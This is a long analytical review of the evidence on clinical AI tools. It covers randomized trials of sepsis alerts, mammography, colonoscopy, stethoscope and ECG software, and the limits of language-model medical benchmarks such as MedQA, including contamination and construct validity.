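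*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before COMPOSER was introduced with 1,152 in its first five months of use. In-hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for season, trends and severity of illness predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, which gives an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths.

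More than half of that estimate depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The simple difference between the two periods is 0.8 points, or about nine lives. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison emergency department that continued without the software.

The number of patients counted as having sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while sepsis deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. The departments may have been busier. The alerts may also have led staff to test and treat milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. However, patients in the two periods had similar organ dysfunction scores and other illnesses. A real benefit is plausible, because patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would call a doctor, but its size is very uncertain.

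The 2024 meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts across 18 studies. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias of before-and-after comparisons like the one for COMPOSER.

### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

One of the more favorable randomized trials tested Epic's own model before version 2 existed. It included 598 patients with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department. For patients in the intervention group, the software displayed a warning in the record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the intervention group and 3.0 hours in the control group. Patients in the intervention group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group.

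Version 1 could therefore help in one hospital even though it ranked patients poorly in others. An alert that arrives after a doctor suspects sepsis can still save time if it prompts a pharmacist to prepare the drug. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show how much the software alone contributed. It also reported results for patients who had sepsis, whereas false alarms mostly burden those who don't. Epic (2021) said the study found no increase in harmful treatment, such as too much fluid or too many antibiotics.

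Boussina and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial of a different model in 142 patients, which found lower mortality and shorter stays. With so few patients, a few deaths could change the result, so the trial justifies running a larger one but does not reliably estimate the benefit.

In a Thai hospital, researchers randomized groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert and analyzed 574 patients with sepsis. The share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. Although the model had an AUROC of 0.93, the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff were already quick, so even an accurate alert could save little time. It would probably have more effect in an emergency department like the one in the Epic trial, where control patients typically waited three hours for antibiotics.

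## 2020 to 2026: randomized trials of imaging, endoscopy and heart-disease tools

The randomized trials of sepsis alerts were mostly small. Researchers have run much larger ones in breast screening, colonoscopy and heart disease, with results ranging from clear gains to no effect.

Unlike external validation, a randomized trial can show whether clinicians act on a system's output and how many of the same cases they would have found on their own, because it includes a control group that doesn't use the tool.

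The main analysis is usually by intention to treat, which compares everyone by their randomly assigned group, whether or not anyone used the tool. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients on whom clinicians used the tool as planned, and it can show a benefit that doesn't exist.

Suppose two groups of clinics each have 1,000 patients, and doctors in each group will diagnose 50 patients with heart failure this year. One group receives a useless device. Its doctors try the device on the 100 patients who look most unwell, 20 of whom turn out to have heart failure. An intention-to-treat analysis includes all the patients and shows 50 diagnoses in each group. A per-protocol analysis compares the examined patients, 20% of whom were diagnosed, with the control group, where the rate was 5%. This fourfold increase comes entirely from the doctors' choice of patients. Researchers can adjust for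 age and other illnesses, but records seldom include everything that worried the doctor.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, as older computer-aided detection did.

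A safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the whole trial, the rate was 29% higher with AI (6.4 versus 5.0). Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

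Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that women benefit, because some of those cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, those found between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the detection counts in Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*.

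| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers found at screening | 270 | 217 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI screening would count as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI screening met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The researchers acknowledged that the trial was too small to show superiority, Diagnostic Imaging reported.

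The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the additional cancers found at screening. Sensitivity with AI was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain would have appeared without any fall in interval cancers.

Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. That is plausible, though some small invasive cancers also grow slowly. The next screening round should help show whether AI only brought diagnoses forward, since in that case the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

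Even without that answer, MASAI is good evidence that a screening program with two readers can use this software to eliminate much of the second reading without missing many more cancers. Like the 2008 British trial of computer-aided detection, it is weaker evidence about the United States, where usually only one reader examines each mammogram.

### Routine screening in Germany

The PRAIM study followed the introduction of a different product, Vara MG, at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. The sites used machines from five manufacturers, and the study did not exclude radiologists for inexperience.

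The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged the examination normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The software showed 2,233 such alerts in the AI group, radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts. With the older computer-aided detection, radiologists could expect at best one otherwise missed cancer among thousands of false marks. (In some of the 204 cases, the other radiologist might have caught the cancer anyway.)

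After statistical adjustment, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it detected 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could already see the "normal" tag in their worklist. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The team called this a severe selection bias and changed its analysis plan to weight the examinations by who read them and what the AI had predicted.

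Without the weighting, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only about 8%. Recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. Tests on simulated data and a placebo analysis both supported the method. Still, readers have to trust the statistical model, which they don't have to do with a randomized trial like MASAI.

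The additional cancers also differed from those in MASAI. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, which often grows slowly. The increase in invasive cancer could have been due to chance. The 2025 report had no data on interval cancers. PRAIM shows that ordinary screening sites can use such software on a large scale, and its results point in the same direction as MASAI's, but it is weaker evidence on the size of the benefit.

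### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer.

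A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that computer-aided detection software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, by 8.1 percentage points. In Britain, the COLO-DETECT trial tested a system called GI Genius in routine practice and found that more adenomas were detected per procedure with it, according to The Hospitalist.

However, the gains are mainly in tiny polyps, which seldom become dangerous. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors using the software also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are generally harmless. Each removal adds laboratory costs and may worry the patient. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* notes that nobody has yet confirmed that the extra detections prevent cancer deaths. The evidence linking higher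 detection rates to fewer later cancers comes from comparing doctors who differ in skill. A doctor who finds more adenomas by inspecting the bowel carefully may also find more of the dangerous ones, whereas software that mostly helps find tiny polyps may raise the detection rate with less effect on cancer.

Studies of routine use have found smaller gains or none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of nonrandomized studies that found no benefit. It also cites an international randomized trial in everyday colonoscopy in which experienced doctors gained nothing, so randomization alone does not explain the difference.

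Their own study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without GI Genius, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

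Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the colonoscopy, the rate for these doctors after AI was almost the same as before. Experienced doctors may have shown no gain partly because the 5 mm limit leaves out the tiny polyps that account for much of the benefit in trials. How they used the software may also have mattered. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and false marks could be tiring.

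Guideline bodies disagreed about this evidence in 2025. A panel convened by the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favor. A panel's position depends largely on how it weighs a possible reduction in cancer against a certain increase in polyp removals and follow-up colonoscopies.

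### Unaided detection after months with AI

Four Polish centers introduced polyp detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, saw their adenoma detection rate fall from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

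In the later period, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, so a trial run only in those months would have reported a gain of about three points. But even with AI, the rate was lower than in the period before AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit in this way, because doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may perform worse than usual when it is off.

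This would be a serious problem for the colonoscopy trials if the drop was real and AI caused it, but neither is certain. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022 and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

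The results also varied widely between doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be due to chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, although they performed about a quarter of the later colonoscopies. Doctors or centers that start with unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

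The Norwegian study found no such loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That makes a lasting drop as large as the Polish one (0.69) unlikely, at least for polyps of 5 mm or more. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Both results could be right if the effect is temporary. The Norwegian study therefore does not test the suggestion about control groups in trials.

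In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when software reliably does one part. They recommended measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular work with the software off. Budzyń's team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses. That is a fair description, because the result justifies running a trial with a control group of doctors who never use AI but is a poor basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose.

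### An AI stethoscope in British general practice

The TRICORDER trial tested an electronic stethoscope that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) or valve disease.

Earlier evidence of accuracy was encouraging. The algorithm for weak pumping had an AUROC of 0.85 in patients at several London sites, using recordings made by many different operators. *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* noted that the device upgraded a tool doctors already used every day, and that this might overcome the difficulty of getting clinicians to keep using new devices.

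*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) randomized 205 general practices. The 96 practices in the intervention group, with about 702,000 registered patients, received AI-enabled stethoscopes and training, while the other 109 continued as usual. Doctors could use the device at their discretion. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the intervention group was 0.94 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* (Hinze) reports that the intention-to-treat results for atrial fibrillation and valve disease were also not significant.

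Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, an average of about 13 for each of the 972 clinicians who used it. By the end of the study, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it only rarely (Digital Health, *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*, 2026). Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, said the device added steps to a consultation and did not connect well with patient records (Medcalf, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial College London).

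In the per-protocol analysis, by contrast, patients examined with the device had 2.33 times the rate of heart failure diagnosis of matched patients in control practices, and 3.45 times the rate of atrial fibrillation diagnosis. The researchers presented this analysis at a conference in August 2025, and newspapers reported that the device doubled the detection of heart failure. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, points out that the intention-to-treat result became widely known only with the full paper in 2026.

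Lumley notes that the per-protocol analysis included only about half of the examined patients, because the team couldn't link the others to their records. The analysis also lost the protection of randomization. Doctors presumably used the device when they suspected heart trouble, and according to a comment on Lumley's article, the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. The team tried to match them with similar patients, but could use only the information in the records.

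A rough calculation suggests that the matching was incomplete. The intervention practices recorded 1,342 new cases of heart failure. If the overall increase was 2%, the upper limit of the intention-to-treat result, about 26 of those cases were additional. If the device multiplied detection by 2.33, those 26 would imply about 46 diagnoses among all the patients examined, or one for every 280 examinations. That seems very few for patients with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, so the true effect of an examination was probably smaller than 2.33, though the confidence interval is wide (1.28 to 4.26).

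The main result is good evidence that giving practices this device, with training but without a connection to their records, does not increase diagnoses of heart failure. Because use was low, it cannot show what would happen if doctors used the device on every patient with symptoms. Doing so would also give them more false alarms to deal with, since a blood test or scan found no heart failure in two-thirds of the people the device flagged for it.

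The same kind of tool did better in Nigeria. In a randomized trial described in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease compared with routine obstetric care. Heart scans are scarce in such settings, so routine care was probably missing more cases.

### Electrocardiograms that doctors had already ordered

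An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Researchers have trained neural networks to find signs of a weakly pumping heart in ECGs that look normal to a doctor. The EAGLE trial tested one in the United States on ECGs that clinicians had ordered for other reasons, so the predictions required no extra tests.

EAGLE randomized 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. Teams that received the AI result diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the control group, or about one additional diagnosis for every 200 patients, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*. Almost any tool that sends more people for scans will find more disease, but the two groups ordered similar numbers of heart scans, so the additional diagnoses probably came from choosing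 the right patients to scan. EAGLE did not show that earlier diagnosis helped patients live longer.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial in Taiwan that measured deaths among 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. When the software classified a patient's risk of death as high based on their ECG, it sent the physician a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a relative reduction of 17% (confidence interval 1% to 30%).

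The reduction occurred mainly in patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their physicians got a warning. That is the pattern to expect if the alerts worked. But the interval nearly includes no effect, and physicians at other hospitals may respond differently or have fewer intensive care beds. A second trial elsewhere would be more useful than further accuracy studies of the same software.

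### What might explain the differences

The main trials differed in what clinicians had to do, as well as in the outcome.

| Trial | What clinicians had to do | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Read mammograms, usually with one reader instead of two | Interval cancers | No worse, with 44% less reading |
| Colonoscopy (20 trials) | Check marks on the usual video screen | Patients with an adenoma found | Up 8.1 points |
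| TRICORDER | Choose a different stethoscope and make a recording | New heart failure diagnoses | No increase |
| EAGLE | Read one more result from an existing ECG | Diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart | 2.1% against 1.6% |
| Taiwan | Respond to a warning about an existing ECG | Death within 90 days | 3.6% against 4.3% |

TRICORDER was the only one of these trials in which the software ran only when a busy doctor decided to use it, and the only one that showed no gain. In MASAI and the two ECG trials, the software worked on images or recordings the clinic was already making. This is probably the most important difference, although there are too few trials to separate its effect from those of the other differences. It also can't be the whole explanation, because polyp detection software runs on the usual video too and still adds little for some experienced doctors.

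Success also depends on how much room there is to improve. Polyp detection software helped only the less experienced Norwegian doctors, and the Nigerian stethoscope trial took place where routine care had few ways to find the disease. MASAI is unusual because two radiologists were already doing the reading, so its software could be valuable just by matching their results with less reading.

The choice of outcome affects how easily a trial succeeds. Software that flags more patients will usually raise the number of diagnoses, and colonoscopy software can raise the adenoma detection rate by finding polyps that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers and deaths are harder to reduce. Only MASAI and the Taiwanese trial used one of these as the main outcome, and MASAI was designed to show only that AI was no worse.

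The review by Han and colleagues found a positive primary result in 70 of 86 randomized trials (81%), but most of those positive results concerned diagnostic yield or accuracy. Many of the trials were in gastroenterology or radiology, and most took place at a single center. The 81% therefore mainly measures how often AI helps specialists find more of what they are looking for, at centers that chose to test it.

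Unpublished trials could lower that figure considerably. If another 40 trials had found no benefit and gone unpublished, the share with positive results would be 70 of 126, or 56%. Nobody knows how many such trials exist. TRICORDER also shows that publication alone doesn't solve the problem, because for several months only the more favorable of its two analyses was public.

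## 2022 to 2026: language models and medical benchmarks

Each tool in the trials above does one job, such as marking polyps or reading an ECG. A large language model can attempt almost any task that involves text, so no single measure of accuracy suits it. Developers mostly tested these models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

### Scores on licensing questions

The best-known benchmark of this kind, MedQA, uses questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient and lists possible answers, for example diagnoses or next steps. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years tested models on public benchmarks built from medical examinations, most often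 MedQA.

Scores on medical benchmarks rose quickly. In 2023, GPT-3.5 answered 42.8% of questions correctly on Japan's licensing examination and GPT-4 answered 81.5%, according to *Accuracy of ChatGPT on Medical Questions in the National Medical Licensing Examination*. Four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. On MedQA, OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 96% by 2024, according to *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025). In a 2026 test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of 500 MedQA questions correctly.

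A benchmark this close to its ceiling is of little use for choosing between good models. In the same 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% and a specialized clinical tool, OpenEvidence, scored 89.6%, a difference of three questions.

*Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash on German Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* reports that three chatbots scored 93% to 96% on questions where medical students averaged 35%. Two of the three did worse as the questions got longer, so they may also do worse on text as long as a hospital record.

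### How test questions get into training data

Benchmark contamination usually happens without cheating, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks for others to use. Copies then appear in papers, code collections and revision sites. The Covid-19 image collections had a similar problem with duplicate X-rays, but outsiders could inspect those collections, whereas most leading language model developers don't release their training data.

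Researchers commonly look for contamination in three ways. The most direct is an overlap search, in which someone with access to the training data looks for long runs of words from the test questions. It finds exact copies but can miss a paraphrase, a translation or a forum post that discusses the answer.

Outsiders can instead test whether a model trained on a question by giving it the first half and asking it to continue. If the model reproduces the second half word for word, including arbitrary details such as the patient's age and blood pressure, it has almost certainly trained on the question. Failing to reproduce the text is much weaker evidence that it did not, because a model may have learned the answer to a question without being able to recite it.

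The third method uses questions written after the model's training data ends. If accuracy is much lower on new questions than on old ones of equal difficulty, contamination is a likely cause. Examinations change from year to year, so researchers need the scores of human candidates on both sets to compare their difficulty. The Japanese study used exam papers from 2019 and 2025, but its overall figures pool the two, so they can't be read as scores on unseen questions.

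Benchmark makers can also put a "canary string", a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can filter the files out of training data. They can also restrict the test to material newer than a certain date. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the makers of 56 medical benchmarks took such precautions. They used MedCheck, their audit tool, which has 46 criteria. A language model gave the first scores, and three researchers then corrected them.

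Of the 56 benchmarks, 49 (88%) did not address contamination, 37 were not diverse or representative enough, 31 had no clear expert review of their data, and 25 left safety and fairness out of their design. The audit relied on public documents, so a team that checked for contamination without reporting it would have failed. The 88% is therefore the share of benchmarks whose users have no assurance about contamination, not the share that are contaminated.

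### Memory, test-taking and medical knowledge

A model can pick the right option because the question was in its training data, because it is good at multiple-choice tests, or because it can reason through the medical problem. Altering the questions helps distinguish these explanations.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician judged this to be the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered the original and modified versions of those 68.

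| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

Both versions of each question require the same medical knowledge, so a model that had worked out the answer should have identified it as missing from the options. The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

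Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching. Pattern matching probably explains part of them, but the altered questions may also be harder. A candidate has to confidently reject every other option to choose "none", and that answer may rarely be correct in the exams that models train on. No physicians took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen. All six models are now old.

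Experiments with images come closer to separating memory from test-taking skill. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on picture quizzes from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. Much of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because the text often gives enough information to answer.

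The team therefore picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. The text of a question might be only "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them, while guessing among five options would give 20%. Most of the other models also did much better than chance without the pictures.

Further changes to these questions show what GPT-5 was relying on.

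| Change to the 175 questions | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The bottom row is the most informative because GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance when the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones. If it had simply memorized the correct diagnoses, it could still have picked them out, so the original wrong options must have been helping. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, and a good test-taker can exploit that. Memory may still have played a part, because when the text is so short, the set of options may be the only thing that identifies the question. The effect of reordering is less certain because it amounts to ten questions.

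In another experiment, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Accuracy was also still far above chance, so the model often did respond to the new image.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions without pictures because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor who hadn't received the scan should. The benchmark counts a refusal as wrong and a lucky guess as right, so training for a high score will tend to produce a model that guesses.

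### Does MedQA predict performance on patient records?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Licensing examinations have some construct validity when people take them. Researchers have compared doctors' scores with their later careers, and anyone who sits the examination has also spent years on wards. Alaa and colleagues argue that there is no compelling reason to assume the examinations are also valid for language models, and they tested MedQA against records from a large academic hospital.

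For each question, the researchers found ten physician notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the assessment and plan. They then tested whether models that answered the question correctly also gave the correct answer for the matching patients. The table shows four of the seven models they reported, and its last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Records, after a right MedQA answer | Records, after a wrong MedQA answer |
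|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |

Accuracy on the records is a weighted average of the last two columns. For PMY MedLlama, 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × x, which gives x = 0.09.

Alaa and colleagues concluded that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success with similar patients, because the figures after a right answer are only slightly above the overall ones. This is clearly true for GPT-4. But the last column shows a large difference for the two MedLlama models between topics they got right on MedQA and topics they got wrong, so MedQA provided some information about which conditions those models could handle.

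MedQA scores did not help in choosing between the seven models, because the ranking on MedQA was practically unrelated to the ranking on patient records. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score and the highest score on patient records. However, the comparison covers only seven models, and GPT-4 scored lower on the real notes because it left many of them unanswered. The matching was also rough, since two patients whose notes mention the same drug may have little else in common.

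The team offers two reasons for the lower scores on patient records. MedQA gives models a list of answers to choose from, and every model's accuracy fell as the list got longer. Real notes also contain far more medical detail than exam questions, much of it irrelevant to the decision.

Kim and Yoon reached a more favorable result. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from published studies and found a correlation of 0.59 between MedQA scores and what they call clinical performance. That label is generous, because 78% of the evaluations used clinical vignettes, quizzes or board examination questions, and two-thirds were multiple-choice. The analysis therefore largely compares one examination with others. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, had a correlation of about 0.54 with the same results, so MedQA may predict them mostly because newer, larger models do better at nearly everything.

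### Benchmarks closer to clinical work

Benchmark builders have responded with tests that look more like practice. OpenAI's HealthBench uses open-ended health conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. A grader, usually another language model, checks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. A model can earn credit for asking about a symptom the user hasn't mentioned or for sending someone to an emergency department, which multiple-choice questions can't easily test.

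A benchmark score depends on the grading method as well as on the model. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has 2,263 items drawn from heart patients' records at a Shanghai hospital and from examination data. Open-ended answers received two scores, one for the share of required key points they contained and one for overall clinical quality. On emergency treatment, the two scores differed by 52 points out of 100 for the same answers, and a developer could report either as the model's score.

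The best of the seven models, GPT-5.4, averaged 62.6. Across all seven, the average was 86 for summarizing test reports but only 17 for reading ECG images. The models also averaged 17% on 215 five-option ethics questions, where random guessing would give 20%. A below-chance result from seven capable models suggests a problem with the questions, the answer key or how the software read the replies.

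Realistic benchmarks can also leave out difficult patients, as the retinopathy studies did by excluding blurred photographs. Li and colleagues dropped cases with unresolved contradictions, missing information or poor images. This was reasonable, since nobody can write a reference answer for such cases, but cardiologists still have to treat those patients.

MedHELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2025, covers a wide range of clinical and administrative tasks. *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on documentation, 0.61 to 0.76 on clinical decision support, and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration and workflow. The lowest scores are for administration, where a mistake is usually less dangerous than a wrong treatment, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models are least reliable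 where the stakes are highest. They do show hospitals that a good score for writing notes does not carry over to other work.

BRIDGE, a benchmark from the Mass General Brigham hospital group, shows the largest contrast with examination results. It uses text from patient records, case reports and consultations in nine languages, and its tasks include triage, diagnosis, prognosis and billing codes. The best of 95 models scored 44.8, while top models score about 92 on medical examinations, according to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026).

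BRIDGE and the examinations contain different tasks, so the 47-point gap between models' scores on them can't be read as the performance models lose with real patients. Guessing gives the right answer to a five-option question 20% of the time, but almost never picks the right billing code from a list of thousands. A score of 44.8 on the second kind of task may therefore take more skill than 60 on the first. To measure a loss, researchers would have to give models the same task in a tidy and a realistic form. Physicians' scores on BRIDGE would also be a better baseline than the models' examination scores.

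Some companies now measure their software's performance in routine use. *KnowBench* (2026), from the medical documentation company Knowtex, compares the software's drafts with the versions clinicians sign, and reports an "effort reduction" of 97.99% over more than a million visits. Using real patient visits is a clear advance on examination questions, but an error that the doctor misses raises the score as much as a correct sentence does. Knowtex also trains its software on the same measure, so the software may get better at producing drafts that doctors accept without becoming more accurate.

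### Doctors' own questions

Companies sell specialized tools to doctors partly by arguing that general chatbots are less reliable. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared two of these tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. heise online reported the benchmark scores in *Leading LLMs clearly outperform specialized small language models*.

| | MedQA | HealthBench |
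|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

HealthBench has a weakness here, because OpenAI made both the benchmark and GPT-5.2. *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation*, a critical blog post, notes that the study acknowledges this and treats HealthBench as supplementary. OpenAI's dual role might help explain why GPT-5.2 leads on HealthBench but not on MedQA, though it can't easily explain why Google's and Anthropic's models also beat the specialized tools by 14 points or more.

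The study's main evidence came from 100 real questions asked by physicians. Twelve US physicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reported that the raters again preferred the general models. The specialized tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*.

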